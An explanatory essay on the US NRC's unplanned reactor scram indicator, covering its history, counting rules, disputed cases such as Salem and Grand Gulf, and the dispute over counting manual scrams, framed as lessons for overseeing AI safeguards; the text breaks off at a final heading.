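# Unplanned reactor scram counts as safety performance indicators, and what they offer AI safeguard oversight

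## Reactor scrams and the oversight process that counts them

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods into the core. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tracked each power reactor's unplanned scrams relative to its operating hours and compared that rate with fixed thresholds. A reactor whose rate crosses a threshold gets more inspection. The scram rate is one of the performance indicators that plants report every quarter as part of the NRC's wider inspection and assessment programme, the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). AI safeguards, meaning the technical or human checks that stop, block or escalate an unwanted action by an AI system or its user, also act from time to time, and a regulator could in principle count those occasions too. How informative that count would be depends on details that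 reactor regulators have had since 2000 to work out.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. If enough of those split other atoms, the process sustains itself, which the Idaho National Laboratory's history *Proving the Principle* defines as a chain reaction. A reactor is critical when each fission releases enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. The NRC's glossary entry *Criticality* uses the term for a reactor's normal operating condition. The NRC divides the number of scrams by the hours a reactor spends in this condition, called its critical hours.

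Control rods absorb neutrons. With the rods fully in, fission no longer yields enough neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, a state that NRC's *Subcriticality* describes. A scram brings the reactor to this state quickly. At pressurized water reactors, the most common type, the rods usually go in within two to four seconds, according to the reference article *SCRAM*. The protection system can start a scram automatically, or an operator can start one by hand, and NRC's *Scram* includes both.

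The fuel stays hot after a scram because radioactive decay and leftover fission still produce roughly 6 percent of full power just after shutdown. Decay can produce as much as 1 percent a day later. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, pumps have to carry away about 180 megawatts at first. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the control rods went in as designed, and the accident came afterwards, when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped.

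### A demand is different from a failure

A demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act, whether or not it succeeds. A scram is a demand that the shutdown system met. An anticipated transient without scram is a demand it did not meet, in which the plant suffers an upset of a kind its designers planned for and the rods do not go in. NRC's *Anticipated transient without scram (ATWS)* places this among the "worst case" accidents. The two kinds of event need separate counts, and a low number of demands is weak evidence about failures. If a plant has gone five years without a scram, its operators know only from periodic tests whether the rods would drop.

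So a scram is reassuring about the protection system but worrying about the rest of the plant, where something went wrong badly enough to need protection. The NRC calls such an upset an initiating event. Examples include the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators and the loss of outside electricity.

Regulators have reason to care about upsets that ended safely, because the expected frequency of accidents is the frequency of upsets, or initiating events, multiplied by the probability that the safety systems then fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has two upsets a year and its safety systems would fail to cope with one in 100,000. The plant would then average one accident per 50,000 years of operation. Halving either the frequency of upsets or the failure probability would halve the accident frequency, but scram counts give information only about the frequency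 of upsets.

Even there the link is loose, because upsets differ in severity. In the staff paper that proposed the ROP, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (SECY-99-007), Travers (1999) conceded that such counts are "not necessarily related to risk" by themselves, and added that risk studies often find that rare initiating events matter more than common ones. A turbine trip that operators handle every few years and a total loss of feedwater each add one to the scram count. The case for counting such events anyway was that each is the first step in a sequence that could end in an accident, and that a run of them points to problems that should be fixed.

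The NRC still makes that case. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, gave two reasons for treating scrams as a meaningful measure: disruptions can challenge both safety systems and operators, and scram data is objective and "generally not subject to interpretation". The second reason mattered a lot in the 1990s because the system then in force had become notorious for being subjective.

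### What the process replaced

The NRC has long graded plants, but not always effectively. In the 1970s it used letter grades, and even the lowest, a C, meant acceptable performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* reports that Three Mile Island had B's shortly before its accident. After the accident, the agency introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). A licensee is the company that holds a plant's operating licence.

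Under SALP, NRC staff reviewed each plant every 12 to 24 months and wrote a report with a narrative and numerical ratings for operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Senior managers also met twice a year and put the plants that worried them on a "watch list". NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000), a plain-language guide to the new process, describes both.

NRC reviewers who examined three of the agency's regional offices found that each ran SALP somewhat differently and wrote reports in its own style, which made plants in different regions hard to compare. SALP also had no failing grade, so plants that had shut down because of poor performance had no natural place on the scale, and the regions rated them differently. Lochbaum (2014) wrote in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the assessments drew on so much material over so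 long a period that an assessor could easily pick a few examples to fit a preconceived view. Lochbaum called the ROP "less imperfect than SALP". At a 1997 meeting on the assessment system, recorded in NRC's *Meeting Summary on Integrated Review of Assessment* (1997), participants called SALP untimely and the watch list misleading, open to political pressure and unfair to companies that had no chance to respond.

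Travers accepted much of this criticism, describing NRC action as at times "neither scrutable nor predictable". The complaints are mostly about consistency and openness. They do not establish that SALP misjudged particular plants, and Travers credited regulation with part of the industry's improvement over the previous ten years. But if two offices can rate the same record differently, a company cannot tell what it must do to improve, and an outsider cannot check whether the regulator is being fair.

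Two rival replacements were proposed in 1998. NRC staff wanted to score individual inspection findings, add up the scores and compare the totals with thresholds. The agency's Commissioners objected to the scoring, to the apparent use of enforcement as a driving force, and to labelling performance by colour. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed relying on a small set of objective indicators, with thresholds marking where the company should respond, where the regulator should respond and where performance became unacceptable. After a four-day public workshop that autumn, the staff produced a design that combined indicators and thresholds with a programme of inspection. It had twenty indicators, compared with the eleven the industry had suggested. Despite the Commissioners' objection, it also labelled performance by colour, from Green for expected performance,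 through White and Yellow, to Red for an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

In 1997 GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the NRC tell companies in advance what sanctions would follow if they left problems uncorrected. The NRC refused at the time, but the new process included an Action Matrix, a table that sets out how the agency will ordinarily respond at each level of performance.

By then the NRC had already suspended SALP, with the Commission's approval in September 1998. Travers submitted the new design on 8 January 1999. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records that the Commission approved its concepts and a pilot that June. The NRC tried the process at thirteen reactors on nine sites and extended it to all 103 operating plants at the start of April 2000.

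### Three areas and seven cornerstones

The designers started with the NRC's mission of protecting public health and safety, divided it into three performance areas, and divided those into seven "cornerstones" before deciding what to measure. King's staff re-examined this structure a quarter of a century later and judged it still valid.

| Performance area | Cornerstone | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating Events | Keep upsets that challenge safety functions infrequent |
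| Reactor safety | Mitigating Systems | Keep the systems that respond to upsets available and reliable |
| Reactor safety | Barrier Integrity | Keep the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment intact |
| Reactor safety | Emergency Preparedness | Make sure the plant can carry out its emergency plan |
| Radiation safety | Public Radiation Safety | Limit the public's exposure from routine operation |
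| Radiation safety | Occupational Radiation Safety | Limit workers' exposure from routine operation |
| Safeguards | Security (originally Physical Protection) | Protect against sabotage and the loss of radiological material |

"Safeguards" here has its nuclear meaning of protection against sabotage and theft, which is different from its meaning in "AI safeguard".

The four reactor-safety cornerstones follow the order of an accident. Something upsets the plant, the systems meant to handle the upset fail, the physical barriers fail, and the emergency plan is the last defence. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* lists the scram indicator under the first cornerstone, Initiating Events, with indicators for unplanned power changes and scrams with complications. Mitigating Systems has its own indicators, which cover the condition of the pumps and generators that respond to an upset. The NRC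 needs both kinds of information because a plant can have an excellent scram record and a poor standby generator.

### What indicators leave to inspectors

For each cornerstone, the designers considered whether a numerical indicator could measure performance adequately. A suitable indicator had to be objectively measurable and verifiable, give a reasonable sample of performance, allow a threshold to be set, and encourage sensible behaviour by both company and regulator. It also had to leave time to correct a problem before it became dangerous. Inspectors would examine any area that had no suitable indicator, or the remainder of an area that an indicator covered only in part. They would also check the accuracy of the companies' data. This work, together with a review of how well each company finds and fixes its own problems, makes up the baseline inspection that every site receives regardless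 of performance.

Initiating Events was split between event counts and inspections. Travers expected scram and power-change counts to reveal human error, bad procedures, unreliable equipment and design mistakes, since each of those can trip a reactor. Inspectors covered fires and floods, which are so rare that a year without one doesn't show whether the defences against them work. They also covered breaks in the coolant system, which are rare and potentially severe. Safety equipment can also stay in the wrong configuration while the reactor is running without adding to the count, because plants have so much redundancy that such a mistake usually causes no immediate trip.

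Travers wrote that indicators and baseline inspections together provide "a broad sample of data" but are "not intended to provide complete coverage" of a plant's design and operation. He predicted that a limited number of risk-significant events would continue to occur with little or no warning in the data.

The ROP's designers saw no need to assess safety culture separately, including staff willingness to raise problems and management's readiness to act on them. They assumed that a plant with a poor culture would keep having problems until it crossed an indicator threshold or inspectors noticed. That assumption looks shaky. It may hold eventually, but it makes the scram count a late signal of a weakness that managers could have addressed earlier. The NRC later changed its treatment of safety culture. In a review of the ROP's first five years, GAO urged the NRC to monitor those changes aggressively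 and to do more if they fell short.

Companies count their own scrams, so verification also matters. They report voluntarily, but NRC rules require the data to be accurate, and the agency kept the option of fining companies for wilful misreporting. Inspectors have checked samples of the data under a dedicated procedure. King proposed abolishing that procedure and moving its main elements into other inspections, because it had found very few violations and very few of those had changed a plant's standing. The proposal was part of a package that, together with cuts already approved, would reduce direct inspection hours by 38 percent. King argues that industry performance has improved and that inspectors would still visit every area. The low number of violations is hard to interpret, though, since companies may report accurately partly because they expect inspectors to check.

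### From the control room to a colour

In a hypothetical case, a pump that feeds the steam generators fails on a Tuesday in May while a pressurized water reactor is at full power. The water level drops, and the protection system detects the change and releases the control rods, which make the reactor subcritical within seconds. Operators follow their procedure while standby pumps supply water to carry off the remaining heat. The company notifies the NRC under the ordinary event-reporting rules, which are separate from the indicators, and an inspector stationed at the plant looks into what happened. After the quarter ends, plant staff report one unplanned scram and the number of critical hours in a file due by 21 July, following the definitions in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), known as NEI 99-02. The NRC adds the figures from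 the three preceding quarters, so the same pump failure can lead to different results depending on the previous nine months. If the May event was the only scram in 8,000 critical hours, the rate is 0.9 per 7,000 hours, the indicator is Green, and the site stays on baseline inspection provided its other results are also Green. If it was the fourth, the rate is 3.5, which is above the White threshold of 3.0, and the NRC sends inspectors for a supplemental inspection into the cause of the repeated scrams.

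## Which shutdowns count as unplanned scrams

The pump failure in May was easy to classify. The reactor was running, the control rods went in within seconds, and nobody had intended to shut it down. Under the definitions that the Nuclear Energy Institute publishes in NEI 99-02, those three facts make it an unplanned scram. Plant staff can sort almost any shutdown by asking about the same three things in order:

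1. Was the reactor critical? A trip of a reactor that is already subcritical does not count.
2. Did something shut the reactor down by adding negative reactivity rapidly? Negative reactivity is whatever pushes the chain reaction towards dying out, such as inserting control rods or injecting boron, which also absorbs neutrons. A slow shutdown does not count.
3. Was the scram an intended part of a planned test or operation, carried out under a normal operating or test procedure? If so, it does not count.

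Any shutdown that isn't excluded counts as one unplanned scram, even if a spurious signal caused it. Scrams that operators start by hand also count, though that rule has been disputed.

### What the rules leave out, and why

The guideline mostly lists its exclusions without explaining them, but the reasons are easy to infer. The indicator is a rate per critical hour, so counting subcritical trips would add events from a period that adds no hours. Those trips are also weak evidence of how often a running plant suffers an upset. For the count, criticality normally begins when a licensed operator declares it. A scram after that point counts even if the trouble started earlier.

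The word "rapidly" excludes smaller events that resemble scrams. A single rod can drop into the core, or scram alone, while the reactor keeps running. In a half scram at a boiling water reactor, one of the two halves of the protection system trips, but the rods don't move because both halves must trip first. A runback is an automatic cut in power that may insert some rods partway. None of these events counts unless the conditions it creates cause a full scram. A rapid shutdown counts whatever the method, including injecting boron quickly or opening the breakers that feed power to the rod mechanisms.

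Planned scrams are harder to separate out because many plants end an ordinary shutdown with one. Operators lower the power gradually and then scram the reactor by hand. That scram does not count if power is at or below 35 percent and the operators are following their normal shutdown procedure, since they are not responding to an upset.

The same reasoning applies to some shutdowns forced by broken equipment. A plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, set time limits for repairing important equipment or shutting down. If operators shut the plant down by the normal procedure, the shutdown doesn't count, even if the procedure ends with a scram, but if they run short of time and scram the reactor to meet the deadline, it does. If staff do a job they know is likely to trip the reactor, and it does, the scram also counts unless they intended it.

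The count therefore depends heavily on a procedure that the company itself writes. In principle, a company could write an early scram into its shutdown procedure to keep shutdowns that would look bad out of the count, though the 35 percent ceiling limits how far it could take this.

The last exclusion is for shutdowns in anticipation of an outside threat, such as a tornado or a range fire near the power lines. The likely reason is that concern about the indicator should not discourage a company from shutting down as a precaution. At Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast, storms can drive kelp against the cooling-water intakes, according to a 2001 entry in NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of past questions about the indicators and their answers. In the worst case the plant loses its circulating water pumps and then its condenser, which turns used steam back into water. The company therefore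 cut power to 25 percent or less before severe storms. From that level, operators could shut down without a trip.

Scrams caused by outside events have no similar exclusion. When the blackout of August 2003 tripped several reactors in the north-east of the country, companies asked whether they had to count scrams caused by a regional grid failure, and the NRC said they did. Nobody at those plants had done anything wrong, but their safety systems had still faced a real demand. The count is meant to measure how often upsets reach the reactor, so readers who treat it as a tally of company mistakes will sometimes be misled.

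### What changed in Revision 8

These rules come from Revision 7 of the guideline, which governed data from October 2013 to the end of 2024. NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* directs companies to use Revision 8 for data from 1 January 2025. The change to the basic scram count seems to have been small. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-02, Rev. 8* (2024), a presentation to NRC staff that September, listed revisions to the indicators for complicated scrams, power changes, safety equipment and emergency preparedness, but none to the definition of an unplanned scram.

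The industry had proposed adding examples to Revision 8 to show when a manual scram is part of a normal shutdown. One covered scrams after operators have disconnected the generator from the grid. Another covered the first runs of a turbine after major maintenance, when engineers expect some rubbing and vibration. In the industry's view, a manual scram to deal with that vibration would be part of the test, but a scram in response to failed equipment would not. NRC staff raised questions at a public meeting in August 2024, and the Nuclear Energy Institute removed the examples from the draft, leaving them for later workshops. Revision 8 therefore took effect with the distinction between planned and unplanned manual scrams largely unchanged.

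### How disputed cases are settled

When a company and the NRC's inspectors disagree about an event, they first try to settle it with the agency's regional office. If that fails, the company can submit a Frequently Asked Question, or FAQ. NRC and industry representatives discuss each question at regular public meetings. The answers work much like case law, and one that the NRC approves becomes an addendum to the guideline until the next revision incorporates it. Companies can also use an FAQ to request an exemption for unusual circumstances at one plant.

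The scram definition produces fairly few of these disputes. The NRC lists 53 entries that went into Revision 8, covering more than a decade. Six concern the scram rate, compared with ten on whether a scram was complicated. That supports King's description of scram data as generally not subject to interpretation, at least compared with data for neighbouring indicators. The hard cases are still not trivial, and a few show where even a simple definition fails.

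#### Salem: was the reactor critical?

On the night of 22 November 2003, operators began starting up Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey after refuelling. They declared the reactor critical at 1.06 a.m. and later began low-power physics tests, which check how a newly loaded core behaves. During the tests, a control rod dropped into the core. At 5.07 a.m. the crew turned to the procedure for a dropped rod, which required them to insert all the rods if the reactor was subcritical. They tripped the reactor by hand twelve minutes later.

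PSEG, the company that runs Salem, did not report a scram. It argued that plant computer data showed the reactor was already subcritical before the rod fell, that supervisors had known this before the trip, and that the indicator covers only scrams that occur while the reactor is critical. The NRC's resident inspectors disagreed. They pointed out that the control room log recorded only that the reactor was critical, and that an abnormal procedure had directed the trip, which is one of the guideline's examples of a scram that counts. They also argued that many upsets make a reactor subcritical moments before a scram, so a literal reading would let companies leave out those scrams too.

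The NRC's answer, posted in April 2005, was that the event did not count, because operators had tripped the reactor after determining that it was subcritical. This wording partly meets the inspectors' objection. It covers a crew that establishes the state of the core before acting, but a company could not easily rely on it if it discovered only afterwards that the reactor had gone subcritical a second before the rods fell. However, the guideline ties criticality to an operator's declaration, and Salem's operators had declared the reactor critical four hours earlier. The NRC went by the physical state of the core instead, and the evidence about that state came largely from the company.

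#### Oconee: how fast is rapid?

On 31 December 2004, Unit 3 at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina was starting up at about 3 percent power. An operator entered a new target of 15 percent into the control system. Because of an error introduced by a recent software update, the system began raising power as fast as it could before the operator had set a rate. Power reached about 6 percent before the operators lowered the target. The control system then drove rods in at their normal speed, overshot, and left the reactor subcritical. The operators decided to finish the shutdown by inserting the remaining rods.

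The company acknowledged that a conservative reading of the definition would make this a scram. It asked whether normal rod motion was "rapid", and the NRC ruled that it was not. The ruling is a sound application of the definition, but it left out of the scram count an uncontrolled rise in reactor power, caused by faulty software, that ended in an unintended shutdown. The rise was also far too small for the companion count of power changes, which includes only changes above 20 percent of full power. Because the definition depends on the protective action, the scram count omits upsets that staff or ordinary controls stop before that action is needed. Stopping them early is often a good sign about the plant, but it leaves the count an incomplete record of what went wrong.

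#### A false alarm at 28 percent power

A question from 2001 concerned a plant that was reducing power for a planned refuelling outage. Its procedure called for a manual scram at 25 percent power. At 28 percent, operators scrammed the reactor immediately because a report from staff in the plant led them to think that equipment was about to fail and trip it. The problem turned out to be minor and would not have caused an automatic scram. The NRC ruled that the scram counted because it occurred above the procedure's 25 percent level.

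In a similar case a year earlier, a manual scram did not count even though it followed a real equipment failure. Several neutron monitors had failed while a reactor was critical but producing essentially no power, and operators shut it down under the normal shutdown procedure. The scram at 28 percent counted even though it followed a false alarm. These results make more sense if the aim is to have a rule that two people can apply in the same way, rather than to measure how serious a problem was, because anyone can compare what the operators did with what the procedure told them to do.

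The present ceiling of 35 percent would not clearly change the 2001 result. A scram at 28 percent is now below the ceiling, but the exclusion still requires operators to follow the normal procedure, and these operators had departed from it.

#### Grand Gulf: one problem or two?

The cases above depended on what the definition meant, but at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, Entergy accepted that its scrams met the definition and asked the NRC to leave one out of its count anyway. Its *GGNS Turbine Controls Upgrade Scrams One-Time Exemption* (2020) describes a $160 million project to replace an ageing turbine control system that had caused several upsets. The work took place during a 93-day outage. On 25 May 2020, soon after the restart, new speed probes touched the wheel whose speed they were measuring, which tripped the turbine and then the reactor. On 8 August, operators scrammed the reactor because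 a turbine control valve was malfunctioning; the design had not properly allowed for vibration.

Entergy wanted to count these as one scram. It argued that both failures had a common cause, because the same vendor had relied on design assumptions without validating them. It also pointed out that the long outage had left the plant with few critical hours, so each extra scram raised its rate sharply. Entergy attributed up to 33 days of the outage to the pandemic and quoted the original designers of the oversight process, who had warned that a small denominator can produce false positives.

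It also had precedents. In an earlier FAQ about tornado protection, the NRC had required a company to report only the first of several design weaknesses found in one evaluation. In another FAQ, about Grand Gulf itself, repeated power swings during one event had counted once.

The NRC's regional office opposed the request on nearly every point. The upgrade consisted of at least 23 separate modifications, and the two scrams upset the plant independently and involved different components and engineering disciplines. After the May scram, Entergy had reviewed the rest of the modification and concluded that nothing else needed fixing at Grand Gulf. The regional office thought that treating the August scram as a repeat would hide the failure of that review. The low hours were also not unusual for this plant, which had only about 4,600 critical hours in 2016 and 6,060 in 2018. The office added that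 trouble with the turbine valves, rather than the pandemic, had caused most of the delay.

The regional office has the stronger argument. In the precedents, one event or one evaluation produced several reportable items, whereas Grand Gulf had two shutdowns 75 days apart, with time in between to find the second fault. The point about small denominators is fair in general, but the guideline already covers it by withholding the rate when a reactor has fewer than 2,400 critical hours in a year, and Grand Gulf had more than twice that.

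The timing also suggests that the plant's fifth scram of the year prompted the filing. Entergy filed on 22 December, more than four months after the August scram but only eleven days after the fifth. The regional office expected the plant to finish 2020 with 5,528.6 critical hours. Five scrams in that time give a rate of 6.3 per 7,000 hours, above the Yellow threshold of 6.0. Exempting the August scram leaves four and lowers the rate to 5.1, which is White.

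Both scrams stayed in the count. NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2021), the report of the inspection that followed, lists them among the five scrams that turned the indicator Yellow for the last quarter of 2020. Entergy's later analysis traced all five to one root cause, a lack of engineering rigour and management review in the turbine project, so the company had been right that the scrams were connected. But the NRC found that Entergy had failed to prevent a recurring problem, since scrams related to turbine controls had already pushed the indicator over a threshold in 2018 and four more followed in 2020. If related scrams counted only once, a plant that kept failing to fix the same fault would look better than one that had several unrelated scrams through bad luck.

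### Reporting and correcting the count

Companies have until the 21st of the month after each quarter, or the next federal working day, to report their scram counts and critical hours. If the rate has crossed a threshold, the company adds a short explanation that the public can understand, and the NRC publishes it with the figures. The NRC also emails the file back, generally within two working days, so the company can check it for corruption.

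A company can correct an error in its next quarterly report if the correction leaves the indicator in the same colour band. If the correction would move the indicator across a threshold, the company should send an amended report as soon as practical. It has to correct the figures whatever the reason for the error, and in 2001 the NRC applied this even to data that someone's wilful act had made unreliable. New counting rules do not apply retroactively, so data that was right under the guidance of its time stays as it is, and anyone comparing old and recent scram rates has to allow for that.

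Reporting is voluntary, but every company with an operating reactor takes part. NRC's *NEI 99-02, Revision 2, Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2001) endorsed the industry's guideline for collecting and reporting the data. Even under a voluntary system, a company would find it hard to leave out a scram, because it would have to explain why a second set of records included it.

Two federal rules, 10 CFR 50.72 and 10 CFR 50.73, require those records whether or not a company takes part in the indicator programme. At the time of the Grand Gulf scrams, a company had to notify the NRC within four hours when the protection system shut down a critical reactor, unless the shutdown was part of a planned sequence. It also had to submit a written account, called a Licensee Event Report, within 60 days. Each of Grand Gulf's five scrams in 2020 has its own report, and NRC inspectors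 reviewed all five. A company would also find it very hard to conceal a scram, because a large power station stops supplying the grid when its reactor scrams and inspectors work at the site.

A scram is easier to misclassify than to hide, because an event report establishes that a reactor tripped, but someone still has to decide whether the trip belongs in the count, as at Salem. Critical hours have no event report, although the dates of shutdowns and restarts give a rough check on them. Outside checks on the indicator data are most useful for trip classifications and critical hours.

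### The end of the separate verification procedure

Until 2026 that check had its own inspection procedure, IP 71151, "Performance Indicator Verification", which King proposed to abolish. Besides the few violations it had found, King cited inspectors who thought it took too much time for its safety significance. The staff accepted that verifying the indicators was fundamental to the oversight process, but argued that inspectors could do it more flexibly within other work, mainly their reviews of how companies find and fix problems and their routine monitoring of plant status. Checks on the emergency preparedness indicators would move to the inspections for that area.

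The Commission approved the package in a staff requirements memorandum on 25 March 2026. The Commission changed several parts of the plan, including the frequency of engineering inspections, but left the part on the verification procedure as proposed. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, recorded that NRC staff would redistribute the verification work and start using the new procedures on 1 July.

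King's paper mentions one formal objection from within the staff, but it concerned how inspectors screen out minor findings, not how they check indicators. One argument against retiring the procedure is that the low number of violations understates how much checking took place. At Salem, for example, inspectors challenged PSEG's classification of a trip. The dispute led to an FAQ that was decided in PSEG's favor, so the inspectors had tested the data but their check produced no violation. King did acknowledge that the indicators had generated several FAQs.

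For scrams, the loss is probably small. According to King, every indicator that left Green between 2015 and 2024 involved a kind of plant upset that inspectors will still examine individually. The plan also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. The risk is greater for indicators that track conditions with no visible event, such as the hours a standby pump was out of service. The Commission told the staff to assess the combined effect of this and other regulatory changes within 24 months of completing a related set of rules. It also allowed them to adjust the inspection programme again if safety performance declines significantly.

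## The dispute over counting shutdowns started by operators

Operators' procedures require them to scram the reactor by hand in some conditions, and these manual scrams count like automatic ones. On 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the oversight process was due to start across the industry, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the count. The institute argued that counting them would give operators a reason not to scram. NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), which collects the Commissioners' votes, contains the account of this request.

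Suppose a plant has had three scrams in 7,000 critical hours, so one more would turn its indicator White. The water level in a steam generator is falling, and the operator thinks there is a fair chance of restoring it before the protection system acts. A manual scram now would certainly count toward the indicator. Waiting might avoid a scram, but if the attempt fails, the reactor will trip later and from a worse condition. The indicator therefore gives the company a reason to prefer waiting, and the operator may know this.

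This incentive exists only when the operator thinks the plant might recover without a scram. If an automatic scram is coming anyway, the plant records one scram whether or not the operator starts it first.

### An objection the NRC once accepted

The objection was about fifteen years old by then. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to assess its own plants, had raised it with the NRC in July 1985 and several times afterwards. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) forwarded to the Commissioners a letter about it from INPO's president, Zack Pate. Pate wrote that pressing a plant to avoid scrams was as unwise as an aviation regulator pressing a pilot to fly. INPO had reviewed 61 of the NRC's SALP reports and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often implying that the plant should have fewer. Pate added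 that operators had been slow to scram by hand in several events since early 1988, but conceded that these delays could not be directly attributed to NRC pressure.

In its reply that October, NRC (1989) rejected most of the letter and said it knew of no company that had acted unsafely because of the indicators. But it agreed with Pate about manual scrams, which its indicators at the time left out specifically so that operators would not hesitate to shut down a reactor. It also told Pate that its decisions about plants depended on the causes of poor performance, not on the indicators' numerical values.

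By 2000 neither point held, because the new indicator included manual scrams and the Action Matrix tied extra inspection to the number itself. The industry therefore had a better case than in 1989.

The delays that Pate described do not fit the argument well, though, because they happened while the NRC's indicator excluded manual scrams. An operator who scrammed early would have kept the plant's count down, yet operators were still slow. They may have wanted to avoid a costly shutdown or believed they could fix the problem. Pate suspected that the NRC's general emphasis on scrams put pressure on operators, since the agency had stressed scram trends at most of the plants concerned. If so, changing the definition would have had little effect.

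The evidence that counting changes behaviour was better for maintenance. Pate described a plant where an NRC regional office had pressed for a smaller backlog of work orders. Staff became reluctant to submit new ones, and INPO's evaluators found that an exceptionally large share of the faults they identified were missing from the work order system. The NRC had independently concluded that companies were manipulating maintenance indicators of this kind, especially where they had set goals and were comparing plants. Withholding a work order is much easier than withholding a scram, which operators have to decide on within minutes and under written procedures. Still, the maintenance cases suggest that the objection is not far-fetched.

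### What an automatic-only count would lose

The simplest remedy, leaving scrams started by operators out of the count, would have removed a large part of the data. US reactors had 178 scrams at power in 1998 and 1999, and operators started 67 of them, or 37.6 percent (Spector, 2000, *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*).

Some manual scrams reveal serious problems. On 25 February 1983, operators at Salem Unit 1 scrammed the reactor because the water level in a steam generator was low. Investigators discovered that the automatic system had failed to scram it. They also found that another manual scram three days earlier had obscured the first anticipated transient without scram at a US commercial pressurized water reactor, and that the plant had not properly reviewed that scram. A count of automatic scrams alone would have included neither event. In 1989, the NRC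 used this case to explain why it still studied manual scrams even though its indicators excluded them.

An automatic-only count is also easy to manipulate. Operators who see an automatic scram coming can scram the reactor manually first and keep the event out of the count. The indicator could then improve while the number of upsets stayed the same or rose. In 1989 the NRC had seen only one possible instance of this, but a high count had no fixed consequences then.

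Shutting a reactor down early by hand is usually safe, and it is often exactly what operators should do. Leaving manual scrams out of the count would therefore mainly reduce the regulator's information. If the industry was right, including them would make operators hesitate to shut down, which would make the reactor less safe. Even a modest hesitation effect could outweigh a substantial loss of data, but nobody had measured how large the effect was.

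The Commissioners mostly doubted that counting manual scrams would have large unintended consequences. Commissioner Merrifield had raised the subject at a public meeting about a year earlier. NRC staff, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists had all agreed there that manual and automatic scrams did not differ in risk, and none had mentioned unintended consequences. Merrifield had since asked many plant managers and heard no concern. Chairman Meserve added that it was too late to adjust the thresholds to a different count. Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic and wanted the NRC to concentrate on what had led an operator to scram. All five nevertheless voted to start with manual scrams included. Vietti-Cook conveyed the decision on 28 March, with an instruction to staff to report back on possible solutions by the end of May.

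The industry kept pressing. On 19 May, the heads of the Nuclear Energy Institute and INPO wrote jointly to Meserve with Pate, who by then chaired the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The NRC acknowledged their letter six days later.

### The 15-minute substitute

An industry task force had meanwhile begun drafting a replacement for the scram count. It would count the events that made a shutdown necessary, so that the method of shutting down would matter less. The first draft, in April 2000, counted a problem if the reactor became subcritical within 30 minutes of someone identifying it. By June the Nuclear Energy Institute had shortened the limit to 15 minutes, measured from when conditions first required a rapid shutdown. *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000) includes the June draft.

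Read literally, both drafts would have left out a shutdown if the operators waited long enough before starting it, even though the industry wanted to avoid encouraging such delays.

The trial version fixed this problem. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), a notice to all reactor licensees, defined an unplanned reactor shutdown as one that operators or the protection system carry out in response to abnormal conditions, by an unplanned addition of negative reactivity. To count, the shutdown had to take the reactor from criticality to a shutdown mode within 15 minutes of when negative reactivity began to go in. Operators could therefore no longer keep a shutdown from counting by waiting before they started it, although one that took 20 minutes would still not count. The calculation and the exclusions for planned shutdowns changed little.

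The substitute still counted shutdowns that operators started by hand. If a turbine tripped and an operator scrammed the reactor, the plant recorded one event under either definition. The new name might have made the figure sound less like a judgement on the operator. But in the steam generator example above, the company would have had the same reason to prefer waiting.

### Eight scrams in six months

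The pilot ran from October 2000 to the end of March 2001. Twelve named plants with 21 reactors volunteered, among them Salem, Diablo Canyon, Palo Verde and Vogtle. They reported their shutdowns under the proposed definition while the NRC continued to assess them with the existing indicator. The agency applied no thresholds to the pilot figures. It planned to judge the substitute on five criteria:

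1. How far its count differed from the existing scram count.
2. Whether a companion indicator, for shutdowns in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat, gave data comparable with the existing version and with published rates of such events.
3. Whether companies could report the data accurately with little need for clarification.
4. Whether it reduced the potential for unintended consequences without creating new ones.
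5. Whether it left the reporting burden much the same.

On the first criterion, NRC (2002) reported that plants in the pilot recorded the same eight scrams under both definitions. Eight events are too few to establish that the definitions are equivalent. The NRC staff also reviewed the event reports for scrams in 2000, before the pilot, and found that the substitute would probably have missed 13 of that year's 92 scrams, or about 14 percent.

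The two results are compatible. A substitute that missed 14 percent of scrams at random would still have about a 30 percent chance of catching all of the next eight. The 2000 review is more informative because it covered more than eleven times as many scrams. Its weakness is that NRC staff were judging how companies would have applied a definition not yet in use.

The 13 missed scrams also decided the result on the third criterion. A simple clarification would have brought six of them back into the count, but the working group of NRC and industry representatives could not find wording for the other seven that was both simple and effective. On the fifth criterion, the substitute added no burden as it stood, but the more complicated clarification might have, because companies would have had to consult NRC staff more often. The NRC did adopt a better definition of the companion indicator that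 the pilot had produced.

The fourth criterion was the reason for the exercise. The NRC concluded that the substitute did not resolve the worry that operators might hold back from manual scrams, and would probably increase the potential for unintended consequences. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, since a manual scram would still have counted. The second is less well supported, because the agency described no new harmful behaviour that the substitute would encourage.

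For these reasons the NRC announced in March 2002 that it would keep the original indicator. Its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in force from January 2025, still cites the pilot as the reason the scram count has not changed.

### Whether operators do hesitate

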